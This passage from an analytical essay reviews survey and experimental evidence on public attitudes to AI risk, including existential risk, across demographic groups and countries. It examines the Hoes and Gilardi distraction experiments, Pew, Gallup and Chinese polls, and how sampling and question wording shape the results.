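Priorities matter to campaigners, who need people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or take similar action. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people online on 20 and 21 October 2025.

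The method is called maximum difference scaling. On each of 15 screens, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and had to pick the most and least compelling. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last overall. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the results section shows that it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

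The result supports critics who say that the public's main worry differs from the advocates', since even people who think extinction is possible would apparently rather sign a petition about jobs. But if the theme appealed especially to privileged people, it should have done well in at least some privileged groups, and the only exception to its weak showing that Trippenbach and colleagues name is young adults. They don't discuss race or income, so the test can't show that the theme is equally weak among white or wealthy men.

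Messages about an AI-assisted attack with weapons of mass destruction, which could be an AI catastrophe, beat messages about inequality, which is much closer to what critics such as Gebru want people to discuss, so the results don't clearly count against catastrophe as a theme. The scores also depend on wording. A single unpopular message, about an AI therapist, pulled down the average for mental health, and only three messages represented existential risk.

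Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these tendencies explains reactions to AI. They add that people already in AI safety are unusual in being able to keep thinking about mortal danger and still work effectively. If that is right, temperament may partly explain why so few worried people become advocates, whatever their race or gender.

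Their paper also draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Men and better-off people were more optimistic about AI, while women and poorer people worried more about its negative effects. Trippenbach and colleagues consider two groups easiest to mobilise: highly educated city-dwellers and fairly affluent, socially progressive older people. They chose these groups partly because their members already vote, protest and sign petitions, so the finding that they are easy to mobilise is somewhat circular. Still, it shows how a campaign about AI could attract mostly well-off people even though poorer people worry more.

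### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' argument about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered the experiments, which means they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

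Participants saw five news headlines with opening lines. Depending on the group, these covered existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

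The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. Bold figures remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
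| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people take it somewhat more seriously. It did not consistently make them take present harms less seriously, and in the first study it made AI seem more capable of causing those harms too. Only the second study suggested that extinction distracts people from present harms, with a drop of 0.42 points. That drop narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051), and the third study did not reproduce it. Judging by its reported p-value, the third study is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The estimates from the second and third studies average to a drop of 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which would be too small to matter much even if it were real.

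In the third study, participants also rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones and about equal in impact. The equal impact rating is strange if people take existential risk to mean that everyone dies. Perhaps they rated misinformation and job losses so high that a ten-point scale left too little room to rate extinction higher. But if people really see the outcomes as similarly bad, it makes sense that they put the more likely ones first.

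The experiments are good evidence that people who start worrying about extinction don't stop worrying about bias. They are weaker evidence about attention, because someone can rate two dangers nine each but can't spend the same hour, or the same grant, on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings leave open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and what regulators choose to work on. Crawford and Gebru's complaint was mainly about conferences, donors and research agendas, and an experiment on newspaper readers can't settle it.

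### Whether the messenger matters

If the public mostly hears about extinction from white men, other people might conclude that the problem doesn't concern them. No published experiment seems to have tested this by giving people the same warning from speakers of different races or genders. The closest evidence is from Engagious's messages citing Musk, Altman and Amodei and YouGov's experiment with the technology leaders' open letter, but neither compared those men with anyone else.

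Judging by the polls, who delivers the warning probably doesn't have a large effect on how much people worry. American women are about as concerned as men about AI ending humanity, although they have mostly heard the warning from men. The messenger could still affect whether worried people join a campaign, since they need to feel at home among the people already in it.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could show everyone the same article, varying only the name and photograph of the scientist it quotes, and then ask readers how worried they are about AI, where they rank it among other problems and whether they would sign a petition. They would need roughly 1,600 people per version to have about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions. Testing whether women respond more to female scientists, or Black readers to Black scientists, would take several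 times as many people.

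## Worry about AI in rich and poor countries

Differences between countries are much larger than most gaps between groups of Americans, and they are the best evidence for the population claim. In most international surveys, people in Western countries, especially English-speaking ones, are more negative about AI than people elsewhere. These surveys asked about AI in general, and few pollsters have asked people outside the West about extinction.

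### What the international surveys found

In 2026 Gallup and Microsoft began asking about AI in Gallup's World Poll, and they plan to cover 140 countries. Results for the first 37 appeared that September in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). In 34 of them, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

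Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. He said worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". "Uniquely" is too strong, because two of the three countries with mainly negative feelings are Arab, and he had not yet seen results from France or Germany. People can also worry about AI and still like it. Only three of the first 37 countries were negative on balance, so any of the six he named that were among those 37 must have been positive on balance despite their worry.

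Between February and June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked more than 50,000 people in another set of 37 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across these countries, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited and a median of 41% felt both equally, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). One chapter of Pew's report, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert and colleagues, 2026), describes concerns as "especially widespread in high-income countries".

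The highest figures were 53% in Australia, 52% in the United States and Brazil, and 50% in Canada, according to the Russian news agency АПН in *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). With an average of about 1,350 respondents per country, a gap of less than about five points could be due to chance, so the order of these four means little. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) names Israel as the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. АПН also lists Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh, perhaps because it counted leads that could be due to chance.

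Pew asked the same question in 25 countries in 2025. Half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The median across the 25 countries was 34% in Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*. The median rose to 37% in 2026, but Pew had added countries, so the rise doesn't prove that worry grew.

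Other surveys used different questions but found similar divisions. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

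Public First, the firm behind Politico's extinction poll, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI, and that Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians were the most positive. Just over a third of respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That share is far higher than the 4% of Americans who named AI as one of the country's two biggest issues in the summer of 2026. However, respondents to the Public First survey could evidently name several concerns, and their concern about AI may have been about jobs or schools rather than catastrophe.

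Opinion also differs within the West. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a poll by Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. In the poll, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know.

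| Survey | Measure | Most negative | Least negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Balance of feelings about AI | US, Egypt, Palestinian territories | Positive feelings led in the other 34 countries |
| Pew, 2026 | More concerned than excited | Australia 53%, US 52%, Brazil 52%, Canada 50% | Israel, where more people were mainly excited |
| Pew, 2025 | More concerned than excited | US 50%, Italy 50% | South Korea 16%, India 19% |
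| Pew, 2026 | Expect AI to mean fewer jobs | Australia 76%, South Korea 76%, US 71% | Nigeria 26% |
| Ipsos, 2026 | Nervous or excited about AI | Europe, North America | Asia, Latin America |
| KPMG and Melbourne, 2025 | Willing to trust AI | Advanced economies 39% | Emerging economies 57% |
| Public First, 2026 | General view of AI | US, Canada | Nigeria, Vietnam, India, Brazil |
| Mandate, 2026 | AI already harms society | US 50%, Britain 46% | Continental Europe 35% |

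The division existed before ChatGPT. In 2019 Gallup interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries for the Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll and asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 41% said it would mostly help and 30% said it would mostly harm. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020), in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, found that the share expecting harm was 49% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 47% in North America and 43% in Europe, but only 11% in East Asia.

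The surveys disagree most about Latin America. It was the most pessimistic region in 2019, and Brazil is near the top of Pew's list for concern, yet Ipsos found Latin Americans excited and Public First found Brazilians among the most positive people it surveyed. The results may differ because the surveys asked different questions or reached different people. Ipsos relies mostly on online panels, while Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Pew also found that year that people who use the internet less often were especially likely to worry about AI. Online samples leave out many of these people, especially in poorer countries, so online surveys may exaggerate the difference between the West and the rest of the world.

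That can't be the whole explanation, since Pew also found large differences between countries. But it is a reason to trust Pew, Gallup and the World Risk Poll more than the online surveys on this point.

### Possible reasons for the difference

National income, the most obvious explanation, fits some attitudes better than others, and it fits expectations about jobs quite well. In 34 of Pew's 37 countries, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years than to increase it. About three-quarters of Australians and South Koreans expected fewer jobs, while 26% of Nigerians expected fewer and 27% expected more. People in poorer countries also more often had no opinion, which explains some of this difference. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was the most common answer, according to TechSpot.

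Being Western, or perhaps English-speaking, seems to predict worry about AI better than being rich does. In 2026, South Koreans were the joint most likely to expect job losses and the most likely to think AI would widen the gap between rich and poor (54%), yet a year earlier they had been the least likely to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life. Israel is also rich and relatively enthusiastic. Brazil, Egypt and the Palestinian territories are much poorer than Western Europe but more negative than most of the world. Britain and continental Europe have similar incomes, but their attitudes differ too much for income to explain.

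Gallup found that people who often use AI tend to worry about it less, and that feelings about AI were generally more positive in countries where more people used it. Americans were an exception, which is partly why Gallup speaks of a "Paradox of the Worried West". In Mandate's survey, by contrast, attitudes were more positive where use was higher. In that survey, 37% of Britons and 47% of Americans used a chatbot every week, compared with 65% of Spaniards.

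But as Diego-Rosell told Gault, nobody knows whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust it use it more. Dessewffy interprets low use in Britain and America as scepticism, because the media there discuss AI constantly. Low use would then be a result of worry. It is also doubtful that using AI reduces worry about catastrophe in particular, since in YouGov's April 2023 poll, Americans who often used AI tools were much more concerned about AI ending humanity than those who never used them.

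Distrust of government might explain the difference if people who doubt that anyone will control AI worry about it more. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* attributes American pessimism to widespread distrust and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". A survey by Pew Research Center (2025) offers some support. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but the figure ranged from 89% in India, where few people were worried, to 22% in Greece, where about half were.

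The Netherlands and New Zealand fit this explanation less well. People there trust their governments more than people in most countries do, but they are among the most worried about AI. The direction of cause is again uncertain, since people who think AI is uncontrollable are unlikely to trust a government to control it. In 2026, Pew asked people in seven middle-income countries about their trust in foreign regulators. A median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. A Malaysian who expects China to set sensible rules might well worry less than an American who trusts neither the US nor the Chinese government, though nobody seems to have tested this.

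Expected economic gain is a more promising explanation. GZERO Media suggests it explains the results of Public First's survey, in which people in emerging economies hoped AI would bring growth. In Ipsos's survey of 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse. American workers were also less likely than average to say AI had saved them time at work. About half said so, compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries.

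Americans may also already have more to complain about. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, while the share in the European countries was between a third and a half of that. Dessewffy adds that Europe has not yet had the wave of job losses that Americans attribute to AI, and that a technology is easier to embrace while its harms are hypothetical.

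This explanation is partly circular. A person who dislikes AI for any reason will probably predict that it will damage the economy, so the prediction may not cause the dislike. South Koreans again don't fit the explanation well, because they expect job losses and inequality but aren't especially worried overall. They may also expect large gains, which a question about jobs wouldn't reveal. Pew's question about feelings lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, so a country where most people expect both big losses and big gains could have a very low share who are mainly concerned.

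The media could make Westerners worry more simply by covering AI more. According to The News International, the Pew researcher Moira Fagan explains the pattern on jobs this way, saying that people in richer countries hear more about AI and that people who have heard more are more likely to expect job losses. But the amount people hear can't explain why Americans and Canadians are among the most worried. In Pew's 2026 survey, 48% of Americans and 47% of Canadians had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with more than 50% of people in Japan, Germany, France, Singapore and Sweden. АПН lists none of those five among the most concerned countries. Within the United States, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as likely to expect harm to society as those who had heard a little.

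The content of the coverage may matter more than the amount. Gault points out that Americans have repeatedly heard company insiders say that AI could end all life on Earth. Pew finished interviewing in June, so the burst of such warnings in September 2026 couldn't have affected its results, but milder versions had circulated for years. English is an official or main language in every worried country Diego-Rosell named except the Netherlands, where most people speak it. Ipsos found the same cluster, with people in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain more nervous and less excited about AI. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if English-language media spread the worry.

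The pattern could still be a coincidence, since the group of countries is small and they have much else in common. Nigerians and Indians are among the most positive people in these surveys, though many of them also read English-language news. A proper test would compare AI coverage in each country's newspapers and social media with changes in opinion there over time. Differences between countries at one moment can't show how much the coverage turned readers against AI and how much it reflected a dislike they already had.

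A general mood of worry may explain the worry about AI in Egypt and the Palestinian territories. Diego-Rosell suggested that where people already feel a lot of stress, some of that stress may affect how they react to AI, though he added that Gallup's data can't show how much. War is an obvious source of stress in the Palestinian territories. The explanation doesn't fit New Zealand, Ireland and the Netherlands, which usually rank high in international comparisons of life satisfaction. It may work better for the United States, where distrust and pessimism about the economy extend well beyond AI.

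Some of the apparent difference may also come from how people answer surveys. People in some cultures choose middle options more readily, which would lower the share recorded as mainly concerned even if they were just as worried. People who know different amounts about AI can also interpret the same words differently. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is easy and relevant in one country may be confusing in another.

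No single explanation accounts for all the countries. Income, expected gains and the tone of English-language coverage probably all contribute, but the evidence is too weak to estimate confidently how much each matters. Stephen Cave argues that the West has a habit of equating intelligence with dominance, which would also predict more fear there. His argument doesn't easily explain why continental Europeans were much less negative than Britons and Americans, since France and Germany share much of the history he blames, including colonialism and eugenics. However, general surveys are a weak test of his argument because it concerns superintelligence.

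### Why countries can differ in one way and people in another

Even if people in richer countries worry more *because* their countries are rich, it doesn't follow that richer people worry more than poorer people. Inferring a pattern among individuals from a pattern among groups is called the ecological fallacy. The next table shows how the two patterns can conflict, using made-up figures for two countries with equal populations.

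| | Rich country | Poor country | Both countries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are well off | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Well-off people who worry | 45% | 25% | 42.5% |
| Other people who worry | 55% | 35% | 40% |
| **Everyone who worries** | **48%** | **34%** | **41%** |

People in the rich country worry more than people in the poor country, by 14 points. But within each country, well-off people worry 10 points less than poorer people. Something about living in the rich country, such as its newspapers or data centres, raises worry by 20 points at every income level.

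When a pollster combines the two countries, as in the last column, well-off people seem to worry slightly more than others, although they worry less within each country. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most of the well-off people live in the country where everyone worries more. A worldwide sample that showed richer people worrying more about AI would therefore be poor evidence for the idea, suggested by Gebru's remark about billionaires, that comfort itself makes people fearful. Researchers would first have to compare people within the same country.

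The United States resembles the rich country in the table. Americans are among the most worried people in the world, but upper-income Americans are less pessimistic about AI than other Americans. Across 32 countries, Ipsos found that 70% of workers in high-income households said AI had saved them time, compared with 54% in low-income households. If people worry less about AI when they benefit from it, richer people should worry less in many countries, including poorer ones.

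In many of the middle-income countries Pew surveyed, richer and better educated people were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. TechSpot notes that much of this gap exists because people with less money and education were more often unsure, so it would be smaller among people who had an opinion.

The 2025 Pew survey's results on general concern about AI are the opposite of its results on jobs. Across its 25 countries, which included India, Indonesia and Brazil, women, older people, people with less education and those who used the internet less were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. This is a broad summary, and not every gap necessarily appeared in every country. But it is evidence against the idea that privilege generally makes people worry about AI, which would predict more concern among men, educated people and those who use the internet more.

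Mandate's survey is more specific about gender but covers only nine countries, all Western. Men were more positive about AI than women in all of them. Dessewffy suggests that this is partly because women are the main victims of deepfakes and AI-assisted harassment. That would explain why women are less positive about AI in general, but it wouldn't imply that they worry more about catastrophe.

Differences by age depend on which worry a survey measures. Older people in Pew's 2026 survey were still more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI. But people under 35 were more likely than older people to expect job losses in countries as varied as Canada, France, Sweden, India, Indonesia and Malaysia. According to АПН, young people also account for much of the recent growth in general concern, particularly in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

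A high rate of worry in the West also doesn't mean that most worried people are Western. In Pew's 2025 figures, 50% of adults in the United States and 19% in India were more concerned than excited about AI. The United States has roughly 270 million adults and India roughly a billion, so if Pew's figures are right, this group included about 135 million Americans and 190 million Indians.

Western countries contain about an eighth of the world's people, so Westerners could be a majority of those worried about AI only if they were more than seven times as likely to worry as people elsewhere. Even if half of all Westerners were worried, which is about the highest rate in any Western country, the rate elsewhere would have to be below about 7%. None of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025 came close to a rate that low, and even in East Asia in 2019, 11% expected AI to do more harm than good.

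## Questions about AI extinction and loss of control asked outside the West

Pollsters have rarely asked people outside the West about AI catastrophe, and the greater optimism that Gallup, Pew and Ipsos found there doesn't show that people have no fear of it. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 questions from 50 countries, has only 33 questions, just under 2% of the total, in its four subject groups on extinction, catastrophe and loss of control. None of those groups covers more than ten countries, while the group on general feelings about AI has 161 questions from 37 countries.

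The publicity of September 2026 did little to change this. Politico asked people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain its question about AI destroying humanity. In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, according to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* (2026). All six countries are Western, and nobody seems to have asked the same question in India, Nigeria or Brazil.

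### Surveys in China

Most of the direct evidence from outside the West is Chinese, and the surveys disagree sharply. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey of 1,032 people from May to July 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. Zeng is an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, where Sun works. They defined strong AI as AI that matches or surpasses humans in all aspects of intelligence. Some 68% of respondents said that strong AI poses an existential risk to humans, but 77% said that people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views.

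Zeng and Sun also asked people to describe the risks of strong AI in their own words. The most common worry was that it would be uncontrollable, and some respondents wrote about AI enslaving, replacing or destroying humanity. Others mentioned unemployment and inequality. These answers show that many respondents were familiar with the idea of losing control of AI, although the question about existential risk may have reminded some of them of it.

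The sample was far from typical of China. Zeng and Sun posted an open questionnaire and shared it with contacts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, so people interested in the subject were more likely to answer. Zeng argues publicly that safety should come first in developing superintelligence, as in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). If his contacts tend to agree with him, the survey will overstate how worried people are. But about 29% of respondents were AI researchers or developers, and these specialists were less likely than other respondents to see an existential risk, so their large share lowered the overall figure.

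A later survey of students at China's two leading universities, Tsinghua and Peking, gave a very different result. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students recruited through online forums open only to current students. They asked how worried the students were that "machines with AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race". Only 17% gave an answer that Corvino and Li counted as agreement, while 64% disagreed and 19% were neutral or unsure.

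Part of the 51-point gap between the two surveys comes from the questions. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, so respondents could say it would be dangerous without expecting anyone to build it. Only half of the students thought AI would ever be more intelligent than humans. If 68% of that half had seen a threat, and nobody else had, the total would have been 34%. On that assumption, the conditional wording of Zeng and Sun's question accounts for 34 of the 51 points. Some of the rest may come from asking about worry instead of risk. A person who thinks strong AI is dangerous but a century away could reasonably answer yes to Zeng and Sun and tell Corvino and Li that they weren't worried.

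Corvino and Li conclude that elite Chinese students are less worried about existential threats from AI than people in Europe and the United States. They compare their result with a YouGov poll in which 44% of Americans called extinction by AI very or somewhat likely, but that question was about likelihood, not worry. Torres cites a more comparable poll, in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried about AI threatening the existence of the human race. The gap between that 55% and the Chinese students' 17% is too large to be explained by chance or slightly different answer options. However, it compares American adults in general with some of the most academically successful young people in China. To separate the effect of nationality from that of education, someone would have to survey students at Harvard or Stanford.

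Other comparisons in the same survey show less of a difference. The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of humans, as the least likely of several causes of human extinction. AI also came last when Rethink Priorities asked Americans an almost identical question. Corvino and Li also copied the exact wording of a Rethink Priorities question about how much people worry about AI's effects on their daily lives. Among Americans, 72% worried little or not at all, compared with 49% of the students. Counting every student who gave a neutral answer as unworried would raise the students' figure only to 69%.

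The students also ranked seven or so risks from AI by how much each concerned them. Surveillance got the most first-choice votes (27%) and existential risk the second most, ahead of misinformation, inequality and bias. When Corvino and Li counted all the rankings, misinformation moved up to second and existential risk fell to third. Although the students thought extinction by AI unlikely, they were more concerned about it than about bias, the harm that Crawford and Gebru say privileged Westerners overlook. The students were privileged by Chinese standards, and about 40% were women.

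Zeng's group ran another survey in the days after the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) reports that 566 people had taken part by 4 April. Of these, 33% supported some kind of pause, 31% opposed one and 30% thought it wouldn't work. YouGov found that about 60% of Americans supported a pause that month, but some of the Chinese respondents who chose "wouldn't work" might have supported one if asked only whether they were for or against it.

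Support for a pause is an indirect measure of fear. Some supporters wrote about threats to human existence, and others about unemployment or a lack of openness. Most respondents (91%) wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in public services, so people who opposed a pause didn't necessarily think AI was safe. The sample was again unusual, since 92% already knew about "giant AI models" and 85% had used products based on them.

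*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares how people in Germany and China rated statements about AI's future. The Chinese participants rated AI surpassing human intelligence as fairly risky, with a score of 40 on a scale with a maximum of 100. They gave the same score to AI supervising private life. Criminals misusing AI scored 100 because everyone who rated that statement chose the highest option. This unanimity suggests that very few people rated each statement, so the scores are only a rough guide.

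Censorship could affect all the Chinese results. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), republished from the New York Times, suggests that officials who promote AI as an economic engine may be silencing pessimists. Corvino and Li's questionnaire was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. Corvino and Li thought only their questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States were politically sensitive. If students also felt they should sound positive about AI in general, the true share who worry about extinction would be above 17%, though nobody knows by how much.

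### Polls covering several countries

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, commissioned a poll in 2017 on "global catastrophic risks", which it described as risks that might affect 10% of the world's population. The pollster ComRes interviewed more than 8,000 people in Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, according to CleanTechnica's *Global Attitudes To Climate Change Risks Show Increasing Concern* (2017). *Global population almost as scared of climate change as war*, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that 53% considered the rise of AI such a risk, the lowest figure for any risk on the list. Eco-Business' *Eight in 10 people now see climate change as a "catastrophic risk"* gives the figure for climate change as 84%.

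A figure that combines eight countries is little help in comparing them. If the samples were equal, 53% could be an average of 65% in the four Western countries and 41% in the other four, or the reverse. The description of the risk is also loose, because AI could "affect" a tenth of humanity by taking their jobs. According to Population Matters' *Global risks*, the foundation repeated the survey in ten countries in 2018, adding Russia and Sweden. It commissioned another ten-country survey in 2020.

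In August 2024, the Elders, a group of former political leaders, commissioned a poll of 10,659 people in the United States and four non-Western countries (South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia). The group's *Existential threats* reports that 60% of respondents saw AI as a significant threat, but it gives no separate AI figures for the five countries. Americans made up about a fifth of the sample. Even if all of them had called AI a significant threat, about half of the respondents in the other four countries must have done so too for the total to reach 60%.

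This poll is the best evidence that worry about AI as a large-scale danger is common in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It isn't evidence of worry about extinction in particular. The poll was about existential threats, but 81% of respondents were worried about automation taking jobs and 80% about cyberattacks using AI, and either worry could have led them to call AI a significant threat.

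The Elders also state that 79% of Chinese people want AI development to pause. The figure comes from existing research that the summary doesn't identify. It is more than twice the share who supported a pause in either of the Chinese surveys that included the question, so it shouldn't be used without a better source.

Public First surveyed people in 15 countries, seven of them emerging economies. GZERO Media lists loss of control among the most common fears in the survey and says many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". This summary also combines rich and poor countries, so the fear could be concentrated in either group.

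A much larger project let people raise the subject themselves. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of it, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked them whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their values. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 6.7% raised existential risk, a category that included uncontrollable or misaligned AI as well as extinction. About 5% raised bias and discrimination.

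People in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and South and Central America were less likely to raise existential risk. This is the most direct evidence that the fear is weaker in the Global South, but part of the difference arises because people in some of these regions raised fewer concerns of any kind. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns about AI, compared with 11% worldwide. If people with concerns were equally likely to raise existential risk everywhere, this alone would lower the African figure from 6.7% to about 6.2%. Anthropic found that other abstract concerns, such as governance and misinformation, were also less common in these regions than concerns about unreliability and jobs.

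All the participants were Claude users, who are unusual in most countries, especially poor ones. About 23,000 were from North America and only about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa. A Nigerian software developer who follows AI may have more in common with a Californian one than with most Nigerians. Such similarities should reduce differences between regions, so the difference that did appear is notable.

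The next table lists the results that bear most directly on catastrophe.

| Survey | People questioned | What they had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun, 2021 | 1,032 people in China, many working in AI | Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68% |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | Worried that AI could threaten the human race | 17% |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2017 | Over 8,000 people in eight countries | AI is a global catastrophic risk | 53% |
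| The Elders, 2024 | 10,659 people in five countries | AI is a significant threat | 60% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Raised existential risk unprompted | 6.7% |

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues could in principle fill the gap, but the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* does not report whether people fear extinction or loss of control. It summarises how they use AI, whom they trust and what they expect for jobs. The project questions people around the world every other month through an AI-enabled online interface, and in 2025 it reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. That is an average of fewer than 90 people per country over the whole year, which would be too few to compare most countries.

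The project describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe, which is hard to believe because 67% of them use AI for emotional support at least once a month. Futurism reports that in Pew's 2025 survey, only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) criticises the assumption that such surveys capture cultural differences, and names the Collective Intelligence Project and Google's polling as examples.

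### How samples and wording could change the results

Ipsos (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of 21 countries for Google in 2024. The countries included Nigeria, India and South Africa, where online panels miss many rural and less educated people. Pew Research Center interviewed people face to face in those three countries in 2025, which costs far more but can reach people who have never been online.

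Researchers sometimes narrow their samples further on purpose. *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI* (Rahman, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) compared Britain and the Arab Gulf states using an online panel. It excluded people over 60, because older Arabs were hard to recruit, and people with no familiarity with AI. These choices are sensible for a study of how people weigh AI's risks and benefits, but the results can't support conclusions about the Gulf population as a whole.

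People who have barely heard of AI are hard to poll about it, even when pollsters reach them. Gallup's World Poll first asks whether people have heard of AI and skips the questions on attitudes if they haven't. In trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, Lau and Nugroho found that people generally took AI to mean chatbots, and that an abstract definition confused them. A question about human extinction may seem absurd to someone who thinks of AI as ChatGPT but not to someone who imagines a superintelligence. One South African said that "this thing is gonna kill us", but his reason was that AI knows our weaknesses and personal information.

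Results also depend on how researchers treat "don't know" and missing answers. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), a study of job fears in Latin America, included only people who answered every question in the analysis, including one on their political position. This probably removed many of the people least interested in politics. The study also shows that a small change in wording can have a large effect. In 2018, when people were asked whether robots could take their job or a family member's, 84% agreed, compared with 63% across all four years studied.

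People in some cultures are more inclined than those in others to agree with almost any statement, which could have raised the figures in The Elders' poll. In the United States, 62% agreed that climate change is a significant threat, while the average for the other four countries works out to about 80%. The difference may be real, since those countries are more exposed to extreme heat, but a stronger tendency to agree could also explain it. Pollsters can check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If 60% of one half agree that AI is a serious threat and 60% of the other half agree that it isn't, many respondents are agreeing regardless of what the statement says.

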